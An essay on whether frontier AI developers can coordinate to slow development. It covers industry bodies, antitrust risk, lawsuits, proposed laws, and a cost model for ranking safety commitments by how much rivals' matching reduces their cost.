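Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It is a nonprofit that identifies good safety practices, supports research and helps companies exchange information about risks, and it does not lobby. Member companies fund it through fees and fill its board seats, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*.

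The Frontier Model Forum's most concrete achievement is an information-sharing agreement that all its members signed in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards; attempts to steal or tamper with models; and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. By February 2026, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and used what they learned to write guidance on dangerous biological and cyber requests, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum also publishes technical reports and issue briefs. It divides its work into biology, cyber, nuclear risks, the security of AI systems and safety frameworks, none of which is the pace of development.

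Taking part in the exchange is voluntary, and the Forum's published documents describe no training limits, inspections or penalties. The nearest thing to a rule about pace is an entry condition in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, under which an applicant must show that its safety reviews may lead it to delay or suspend the deployment of a model. A company can meet this condition without ever delaying anything, and the condition does not mention training. The full text of the sharing agreement is not public, and a commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* could not find out how, or whether, the Forum would enforce it.

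Punishing a member would be awkward even if the Forum's rules allowed it, because the companies on the board would have to penalize one of their own, and that company could leave and stop paying fees. The Forum might still help a pause indirectly. A member that learns of a dangerous ability in a rival's new model has reason to look for it in its own, and may come to expect a larger shared loss from racing.

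SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are outside the Forum, although their models are strong enough. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model widely deployed for at least 12 months, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. But members must also publish their guidelines for managing risk, support outside research and contribute money for at least three years.

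### The planned standards authority

In the autumn of 2026, three of the Forum's founders began creating a new body instead of giving the Forum more power. The idea came from an essay that Hassabis published in July, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. He proposed an organization, funded by industry and overseen by the government, that would test advanced models before deployment. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American securities brokers.

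The government did not take on its role. Meta's Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea, and a draft executive order stalled after he and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly objected to new rules. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the body would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and would operate without government oversight, with a launch planned for the end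 of the year or early 2027.

SAFA would support outside testing before deployment, write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and specify how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made. None of these tasks would limit how fast companies develop AI. Accreditation could address the complaint that developers choose their own evaluators. Specifying how to carry out the promises would help rivals compare them, since a waiting period means little if each company decides for itself which research counts.

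Membership was still undecided in late September. The organizers did not expect to assess Meta or most developers of open models in the first round, though SAFA's standards could apply to them once their models became capable enough. According to 李, some people in the industry feared that SAFA would become a barrier to competitors. One person who had worked with the Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another institution.

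SAFA would also lack the legal backing that gives FINRA its power. Federal law requires most securities brokers to join FINRA, so a broker that FINRA expels can lose its business. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the labs first wanted federal oversight. Without that oversight, a developer expelled from SAFA could keep selling its models and would lose only the customers who cared about its membership.

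### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

If the members gave either body the power to set a pace, they might be breaking section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law that prohibits competitors from conspiring to restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight considers this the central legal problem with pacing.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. A developer that decides on its own to delay a training run has made no agreement, and similar behavior by competitors does not by itself prove one. OpenAI could therefore match a delay by Anthropic the day after hearing of it. But Anthropic would like to know beforehand whether OpenAI will match, and the easiest way to find out is to ask.

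Even a public offer can lead to an antitrust case. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, accused the coupon publisher Valassis of inviting a rival to collude. Valassis had suggested terms for ending a price war during a conference call with investors. The FTC did not claim that the rival had accepted. A promise to stop training if others stop has a similar form, but it could be defended on safety grounds, unlike an offer to raise prices.

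If there is an agreement, the way a court judges it depends on its kind. Some kinds, including price fixing and restrictions on output, are illegal "per se", whatever their benefits. Courts judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement to slow AI development can look like a restriction on output because competitors promise to supply improvements later than competition would have made them. The delay falls partly on customers, whom antitrust law protects.

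A good motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the government raised their fees, even though higher fees might have improved their clients' defense. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks no safety argument is likely to save an agreement that a court sees as a plain restriction of output.

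The antitrust risk therefore depends heavily on the wording of the agreement. Developers who invest together in safety research, while each sets its own schedule, are in a much stronger legal position than developers who promise one another to go slower. Amodei's September proposal includes arrangements of both kinds. Common safety tests that a model must pass before further development resemble an ordinary technical standard, while limits on computing power, training runs or the use of AI in AI research resemble a production quota.

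The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint work by competitors. Courts must judge research ventures covered by the act under the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the authorities in time is liable only for actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. The act's definition of a joint venture excludes most agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture, so three developers could probably use the act to study alignment together but not to limit one another's own training.

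Developers also lost the government's guidance on such cases in December 2024, when the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the antitrust agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines had described "safety zones" within which the agencies would normally not object. The agencies began an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 but had issued none by July, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article.

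The withdrawal made joint safety work riskier, but it changed little for an agreement on the pace of AI development. The main safety zone covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20 percent of the market, and none of the zones covered agreements that were illegal per se. In the new inquiry, the International Center for Law and Economics, a research organization, proposed a limit of 25 percent for research collaborations. OpenAI and Anthropic together would almost certainly exceed that.

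Legal risk adds to the cost of a pause that rivals match only if they agreed to match it. Suppose a developer has 10 million subscribers paying $20 a month, and a court finds that an agreed three-month slowdown reduced the value of their subscriptions by a tenth. The damages would be $60 million, or $180 million after tripling under antitrust law. A developer that paused alone would not face this claim, though it would lose more customers.

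### The lawsuit over "pace the frontier"

Four paying users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in Northern California on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They claim that the companies illegally restrained competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They also claim that the slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that the users do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together, even for rules that would reduce competition.

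To win, the users will have to show more than agreement with an essay. Altman, Hassabis and Musk endorsed Amodei's general aim, but none of them publicly promised to delay a particular model, and Google kept releasing models. The private talks about a standards body may interest the users more, although SAFA's reported tasks do not include slowing anyone down.

The case is still at an early stage. In October, the users opposed SpaceXAI's attempts to separate its case from the other defendants' and to invoke arbitration (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By November 16, the judge had refused to separate the company's case (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling does not decide whether the four companies made an illegal agreement, and the suit is still a proposed class action.

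In November four nonprofit groups asked a California state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. The groups argue that the companies endanger the public and so violate the state's unfair competition law. If they won, a court order would make all five companies stop without any agreement among them. But such an order would be extraordinarily broad, and for now nothing changes for the companies.

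### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, and mentioned "waivers of antitrust restrictions" in a footnote. Anthropic proposed a limited waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety. Business Today reported that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, said the three companies did not need a waiver to work together on safety. Each company may be right about a different kind of cooperation, since existing law probably allows shared testing standards but probably doesn't allow a joint limit on training.

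The government officials who would have to support a waiver are wary. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, which he said could look like "moat digging". He had also condemned the withdrawal of the old guidelines, so he seems to favor clearer rules for everyone over special treatment for one industry. Hanley and Rao, who dismissed the exemption request as a ruse, want a way to structure safety talks until Washington takes charge.

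Antitrust experts disagree mainly about whether the agencies should issue guidance. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of them whether a joint slowdown needs special protection. Most opposed an exemption, though many of those who did would welcome guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the 1978 engineers' case might prevent courts from weighing safety against competition. Only one of those quoted was open to an exemption, saying that explicit coordination required either an exemption or guidance. Another preferred direct regulation, arguing that the developers had shown their own incentives would not keep people safe.

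Several of the experts mentioned business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement. Developers could request a letter about SAFA's rules before adopting them. But a favorable letter does not stop customers from suing, so it would not have protected the companies from the September suit. A statutory exemption could block such suits, though it would also remove one of the main protections against developers using a safety agreement to raise prices or exclude rivals.

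### What the White House Accord adds

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

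The Accord covers two companies that SAFA would leave out at first, Meta and SpaceXAI. It has also had some effect, since OpenAI presented its November agreements with outside evaluators as a way of fulfilling it. But the reported measures, including the board committee and the auditor, concern how companies supervise themselves and don't limit how fast they train their next models.

Amodei welcomed the Accord but said it was not enough. He argued that the public would be at risk if even one company broke its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on his November essay.

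### What legislation would add

Amodei's essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a 60-to-90-day wait before a powerful new model may help build its successors, and a requirement that safeguards keep pace with capabilities. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would do the testing. Under the last element, the authorities could block the training or use of a model whose capabilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused.

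A law like this would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a government limit are not conspiring with one another. Tobacco companies, for example, did not conspire when Congress banned their advertisements from television. The law could also impose fines large enough to cancel the gain from violating the limit.

However, the bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress is much weaker. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early draft that would let the government block a model only if it could soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The draft would also override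 some state AI laws, whereas under the proposal in Amodei's essay, states could go further than the federal minimum.

Blocking a single model can leave its developer worse off than a general limit would. If a judge blocked Anthropic's newest model but no other company's, Anthropic would bear the cost of a forced pause while its competitors continued. The waiting period and the limits in Amodei's outline would apply to every covered developer. But a capability limit would still cost the leader more than its followers, as the ceiling does in the two-firm model.

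Other proposals in Congress also focus on emergencies. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Act with four cosponsors in July. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems. These powers might stop a dangerous training run, but they would do little to keep developers moving at the same pace in normal times.

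Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. Casar answered Amodei's essay by writing that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A ban would apply to every developer the law could reach and would remain in force after the leading developers' safeguards improved.

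None of these bills is likely to pass soon. Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI legislation could not be rushed. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, but they would probably still need Trump's signature. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already, with little preparation, require American companies to pace development. A reader of its blog objected that no law allows this, and the bills now before Congress suggest that legislators also think the government lacks some of the powers it needs.

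### How far each arrangement could raise the matching share

Suppose, using invented weights, that 40 percent of Anthropic's competition comes from OpenAI, 20 percent from Google, 10 percent each from Meta and SpaceXAI, and 20 percent from Chinese companies and other developers outside any American arrangement. The last column of the table gives the highest matching share each arrangement could reach if it limited pace and all the developers it covers complied.

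| Arrangement | Developers covered | Legally binding? | Limit on pace? | Highest m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | No | None | 0.7 |
| SAFA, as planned | At first probably Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | No | None | 0.6 |
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceXAI | No | None | 0.8 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | If enacted | Only a court order against a dangerous model | 0.8 |
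| Amodei's five principles | Frontier developers under American law | If enacted | Waiting period and capability limits | 0.8 |

The draft bill's coverage comes from the policy framework on which Anthropic based the bill. Since the first three arrangements set no limit on pace, their actual contribution to m is close to zero. A developer might become somewhat more confident in rivals it meets regularly, but these arrangements don't oblige those rivals to slow down.

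A law would mainly make rivals more likely to comply. If the signatories of the Accord also promised to pause, and Anthropic thought each of them 50 percent likely to keep the promise, the expected m would be 0.4. In the extended two-firm model, with β = 1.9, Anthropic would then expect to lose about 12 percent by pausing. If a law with penalties raised that probability to 95 percent, the expected m would be 0.76 and the expected loss about 5 percent. The law would also make rivals act together, which helps most when customers all move to the best model available.

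With these weights, no American arrangement can raise m above 0.8, because the remaining competition is outside its reach. Amodei wants Washington to slow the Chinese companies by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off Chinese access to data centers elsewhere and acting against distillation. He argues that a longer American lead would give developers room to be more careful. If these measures cut the speed of everyone the law doesn't cover to 60 percent of normal, m would rise from 0.8 to 0.88 and Anthropic's loss would fall from 4.7 to 3.2 percent. But export controls could make Beijing less willing to join an agreement, and a pause of a year or more would depend on such an agreement.

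## Ranking commitments by cost when rivals' conduct is uncertain

A developer has to decide which safety commitments it can sustain before it knows whether its rivals will make the same ones. Outsiders trying to predict its conduct face the same uncertainty. Both can still rank the commitments by cost if they estimate how much of each cost depends on what rivals do.

### Two numbers for each commitment

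The first number, a, is what a commitment costs if no rival matches it. The second, b, is the part of that cost the developer avoids if every rival does. In the earlier terms, a is the unmatched cost and a − b is the matched cost. Between those extremes, the cost depends on the matching share m. If the cost falls in proportion to m,

expected cost = a − b × (expected m)

In the extended two-firm model, the cost falls almost in proportion to m, but this does not hold if customers all move to the best model on sale. For a developer with such customers, the ranking should use the chance that every close rival holds back instead of the expected m.

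The costs in a ranking also need to be measured in the same unit and over the same period. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a lab that puts all its spare computing power into safety research. In the model, customers lose 13 percent of the value of the lab's services over five years, but all of it over two years. A ranking that used the two-year figure for this commitment and a five-year figure for another would not reliably show which costs more.

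### Which costs matching removes

The ratio of b to a measures how strongly a commitment's cost depends on what rivals do. The usual commitments probably rank in this order, from highest ratio to lowest: delaying a release, pausing training, reserving computing capacity for safety, outside testing, securing model weights and publishing risk reports. Nobody has measured these ratios, so the order is a judgment based on what each commitment uses up.

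Delaying a release comes first because the company has already paid to build the model, so most of what it can still lose is sales. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that new models drive its customers' usage and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. Customers can also switch quickly. *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (TechCentral.ie) reports that on Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different companies' models, open models processed 13 percent of the text in April 2026 and more than half in August. Anthropic still collected nearly two thirds of the spending there, so it had lost much less revenue than the share of text suggests. If rivals delay too, the developer keeps those customers and loses only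 the new business that the delayed models would have attracted.

Pausing training leads to the same loss of sales as delaying a release, only later. It can also leave machines idle, and that cost remains, and may increase, if rivals pause too. The ratio should therefore be somewhat lower than for a release delay.

The ratio for reserved computing capacity depends on where the capacity comes from. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligence, over four years. Anthropic describes its own capacity as "a single, fungible pool", so whatever it reserves for safety must come from capability research or from serving customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these two sources, starting from a lab that gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to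 safety and 45 percent to customers.

If the lab doubles the safety share by cutting capability research to 45 percent, Gan's formula puts the arrival of AI that surpasses human experts at about 18.6 months instead of 18. In Gan's model of three racing labs, each lab's payoff combines its chance of winning the prize with the value it keeps even if it loses. Leaving aside the change in catastrophe risk, this delay would reduce the payoff by about 1.6 percent for a lab that acted alone and by 0.15 percent if all three did the same. About 0.9 of the loss would therefore disappear if rivals matched the delay, as high a ratio as for a release delay.

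If the lab takes the capacity from customers instead, its research stays on schedule, but it loses a ninth of the machines that now earn revenue. Some of those customers would go to rivals. If every developer reserved capacity, the shortage would raise prices and each would recover part of the loss. The ratio is probably lower than when the capacity comes from research, which puts reserved capacity in the middle of the ranking.

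A company can also keep such a pledge without slowing down. In the model of three racing labs, a rule that raises every lab's safety share to 25 percent leads the labs to raise their capability research share from 50 to 75 percent and stop serving customers. They can stop entirely only because the model gives current sales no value, but a real developer could also shift some capacity from customers to research.

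Outside testing has two costs that depend on rivals to different degrees. A developer must give evaluators offices, computers and staff time whatever its rivals do. But if testing holds up a release, the developer risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, so this cost depends on what rivals do, as the cost of any release delay does. Anthropic seems to sort its promises on this basis too, because on thezvi's reading of its prospectus, it would accept outside evaluators even if rivals did not, but would not pace its development alone.

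Securing model weights mostly requires engineers, equipment and slower daily work, whether or not a company's rivals do the same. The company loses ground to rivals only through the research time that security procedures take up. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's framework says its recommended security levels will be effective only if the whole frontier AI field applies them. That condition concerns the benefit of security, since Google would pay about the same either way. A company could still drop a promise with a low ratio because it thinks keeping the promise alone is useless, and a cost ranking would not predict that.

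Risk reports rank last. *Who Can Say No?* makes a related proposal, that companies disclose how they govern themselves. This would cost some money and expose the first company to scrutiny, but it would reveal nothing about capabilities and would not require anyone to slow down, so going first would be only a small disadvantage. The disadvantage can be larger for reports that contain technical details useful to rivals, which is why Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment of its speed.

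For reports and some kinds of testing, b could be negative, meaning the promise costs a company more when rivals match it. Williams and colleagues mention a "trust premium" that helps a company known for safety attract customers, partners and staff. A company earns that premium by being safer than others, so it loses some of it when they catch up.

### An example in which the order reverses

The figures below are invented and show only how the method works. They are percentages of annual revenue. (One percent of Anthropic's revenue for the 12 months to September 2026 was about $350 million.)

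| Commitment | a | b | Cost if m = 0 | Cost if expected m = 0.63 | Cost if expected m = 0.855 | Cost if m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release delay | 20 | 18 | 20 | 8.7 | 4.6 | 2 |
| Security program | 6 | 1 | 6 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5 |
| Risk report | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If nobody matches, the delay costs 14 points more than the security program. Full matching cuts the cost of the delay by 18 points and that of the program by one, which narrows the difference by 17. The two cost the same when m is 14/17, or about 0.82, and above that the security program costs more. The risk report costs the least at every value of m.

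Suppose that rivals with nine tenths of the weight will either all match the commitment or all ignore it, so that m is 0.9 or 0. If the developer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that they will match, the expected m is 0.63. The delay then costs 8.7 and the security program 5.4, so the delay still ranks as more costly. At 95 percent, the expected m is 0.855, and the delay costs 4.6 and the security program 5.1. The delay becomes the less costly commitment only when the developer puts the chance of matching above about 92 percent.

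An average also hides the risk of a large loss. At 95 percent, the developer most likely loses 3.8 from the delay, but it has a one in twenty chance of losing 20. A company that could not absorb a loss of 20 might reasonably keep the delay at the top of its list.

The order also depends on how many rivals an arrangement can reach. With the previous section's invented weights, no American arrangement could raise m above 0.8. At that value the delay would cost 5.6 and the security program 5.2, so the delay would rank first even if every American developer were certain to comply. If export controls also slowed developers elsewhere enough to raise m to 0.88, the delay would cost 4.2 and rank second.

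### Predicting which promises a company will break

A ranking by expected cost compares keeping a commitment with a baseline in which every company continues the restricted activity. To predict a breach, an outsider also needs to know how much a company would gain by breaking its commitment while its rivals kept theirs.

In the two-firm model, the gain from abandoning a commitment does not shrink when rivals match it. A delay that costs a company 20 percent of its racing profit when it delays alone leaves it with 80 percent, so abandoning the delay raises its profit by a quarter, even if every rival is also delaying. In the example, the delay costs less than the security program when everyone keeps it, only 2 percent, but a company gains far more by breaking the delay than by dropping the security program.

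The number a is therefore a better first guide than the expected cost for judging which promises are tempting to break. In Gan's model of the three labs, for example, the White House Accord's audits can make development safer by increasing safety effort, but each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up.

How long a developer gains from breaking a commitment depends on whether others notice. Suppose the developer in the example breaks a joint release delay, and rivals release their own finished models a month later. It earns a quarter more for one month and then returns to ordinary competition, so the breach is worth about 4 percent of annual revenue. If it quietly drops the security program instead, nobody may find out, and it saves 5 or 6 percent. The security program is then more worrying, even though dropping it looks less tempting on paper. An evaluator deciding where to look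 should therefore combine a with the time a breach could stay hidden.

Breaking a promise also has reputational and legal costs. Williams and colleagues point out that a company may increase its legal liability if it recognizes a risk, installs a safeguard and later weakens it because of a competitor, since the company can no longer claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

### Reading a record of kept and broken promises

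Past conduct seems like the natural evidence for such predictions, but what it shows depends on what rivals were doing at the time.

In the example, keeping a release delay cost a developer 2 percent if all its rivals kept theirs. A company willing to lose at most 5 percent would have kept the delay, as would one willing to lose 20, so keeping it is little evidence of what either would do alone. It does show that the company passed up the gain from dropping the delay, though perhaps only because it feared that rivals would respond. Keeping the delay after its rivals abandoned theirs would have cost it 20 percent and been much stronger evidence of its commitment.

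A breach that follows a rival's breach also differs from a first breach. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms protect a joint pace by threatening to race if either departs from it. A firm that abandons the pace after its rival does is carrying out that threat, and an observer who counted the two breaches equally would blame it for the conduct that was supposed to protect the agreement. Observers therefore need to know who broke the pace first and what each company knew. A firm that wrongly believed its rival had cheated made a mistake about the evidence, which is a reason for better monitoring but not necessarily for less trust.

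A trailing company is harder to judge. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a firm that is behind always races until it is level, while the leader may slow down and let it catch up. A firm racing from behind might therefore pace once it is level, or it might never pace. So Google's releases in the autumn of 2026, while Anthropic and OpenAI held models back, are weak evidence of whether Google would hold back as a leader.

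The wording in force at the time also matters, because the same act could break one version of a policy and comply with another. Anthropic's original policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with the government, Williams and colleagues report. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this to cases where another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind went in the other direction. Its February 2025 framework said that adopting its protocols might depend on whether others did, and its September version removed that statement, though it still allowed some adjustment of security levels.

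Anthropic removed its pause pledge in February 2026, but not in response to a rival's broken promise. According to itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, gave rivals' speed as a reason. Anthropic conceded that the least careful developers were not yet setting the pace. The record should therefore list this as a promise withdrawn in anticipation of what others might do. It should also note the consequence for Anthropic, which changed its policy openly and had to defend the change.

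Some promises fail for reasons unrelated to rivals. Obsolete reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had set capability thresholds for its next level of safeguards but had not defined the detailed "warning sign evaluations" it promised in 2023. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to its October 2024 revision. Writing such tests in advance takes expert work but should lose the company few customers, so a cost ranking would have put this promise near the bottom. Anthropic could also drop it with little publicity, and the cost of breaking a promise can matter as much as the cost of keeping it.

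Anthropic's six-week training delay is better evidence of what a company will do alone, because no rival had promised to match it. But it shows only that Anthropic was willing to accept the losses from those six weeks, and Lifland's estimate that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by two or three days suggests that those losses may have been small.

### Costs that nobody has measured

The method's most obvious weakness is that a and b are guesses. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" in its draft prospectus but did not disclose what it spends on safety research. The closest public figure is for one sample week in July, when about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work. Even exact accounts would give only part of a, because they would not include customers lost because of a delay.

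Even rough numbers can show which parts of a ranking are reliable. In the example, the security program costs 5 points when everyone matches, so the release delay can fall below it only if b is more than 15 of the delay's 20 points. If b were 14, the delay would rank first at every m, so the two could be ranked without predicting what rivals will do.

The evidence falls on both sides of that threshold. The gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants from everyone implied that about four fifths of the cost of waiting alone was business lost to rivals, though that estimate was probably too high. Usage data from Azure and OpenRouter suggested a much lower share. It is therefore uncertain whether rivals' conduct would change the order, and anyone ranking the commitments should say so. The risk report's place in the ranking is more certain, because it costs less than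 the other two even when everyone matches.

### Convenient beliefs about rivals

A developer can make a costly commitment look too costly to keep by claiming that its rivals will not match it. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organizations with safety frameworks in October 2025 considered, explicitly or implicitly, the risk of their models relative to competitors' models. They explain that such comparisons can be wrong even when made in good faith, because companies do not share all their safeguards and different techniques can achieve the same result. A company is also likely to overrate its own measures and underrate those of others, and competition strengthens that bias.

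The two numbers show how much of a commitment's cost this excuse can cover. In the example, pessimism about rivals can add as many as 18 points to the cost of the release delay but only one point to the cost of the security program. Because the security program costs nearly the same whatever rivals do, a developer that dropped it could not reasonably blame that cost on rivals that had none.

For promises with a large b, developers could publish their estimates of m in advance so that outsiders could check them. If a company gave its rivals a 20 percent chance of matching on four occasions and they matched on three, its fifth estimate would be less credible. Outside forecasters could publish their own estimates too. Both practices would make it harder for a company to adjust its estimate to suit a decision it had already made, though neither would reveal what the company privately believes.

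### Beliefs that make themselves true

Beliefs about rivals can also cause the conduct they predict. In the middle range of risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms would do better if both paced, but each races if it expects the other to race. A ranking that assumes a low m could therefore help produce a low m if developers act on it.

The cost of holding back depends on what rivals would do if a developer held back, but most evidence about rivals comes from periods when that developer was racing. In an assurance game, companies that would gladly match a pause still race as long as everyone else does, so their past speed is poor evidence of how they would respond to restraint.

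Rivals may not respond to restraint by slowing down, however. In Gan's model of the three racing labs, when one lab slows slightly, the others also slow if the commercial prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's baseline sets the ratio at exactly three, where a small slowdown draws no response and a large one makes rivals slow only part of the way. A developer could therefore be wrong to assume either that rivals will follow its example or that they won't.

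### Reporting a range

Since no single value of m is safe to assume, a ranking should give each commitment's cost as a range and state the assumption about rivals at each end. The entry for the release delay could read: "20 percent of annual revenue if no rival matches, 3.8 percent if rivals with nine tenths of the competition do; more expensive than the security program unless m exceeds 0.82." The security program would range from 6 to 5.1 percent, and the risk report would cost 1 percent in both cases. A separate column should give the gain from breaking the commitment while rivals keep it, and how long a breach could stay hidden.

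A rule that binds every developer lowers their costs most for commitments with a wide cost range, so legislators can use the width of the range to judge how much a rule would help. In the previous section's example, a law with penalties raised the expected m from 0.4 to 0.76. That would cut the expected cost of the release delay by about 6.5 points and the cost of the security program by less than 0.4 points. When the range is narrow, a developer can keep the commitment alone at almost the same cost, so waiting for rivals saves it very little.
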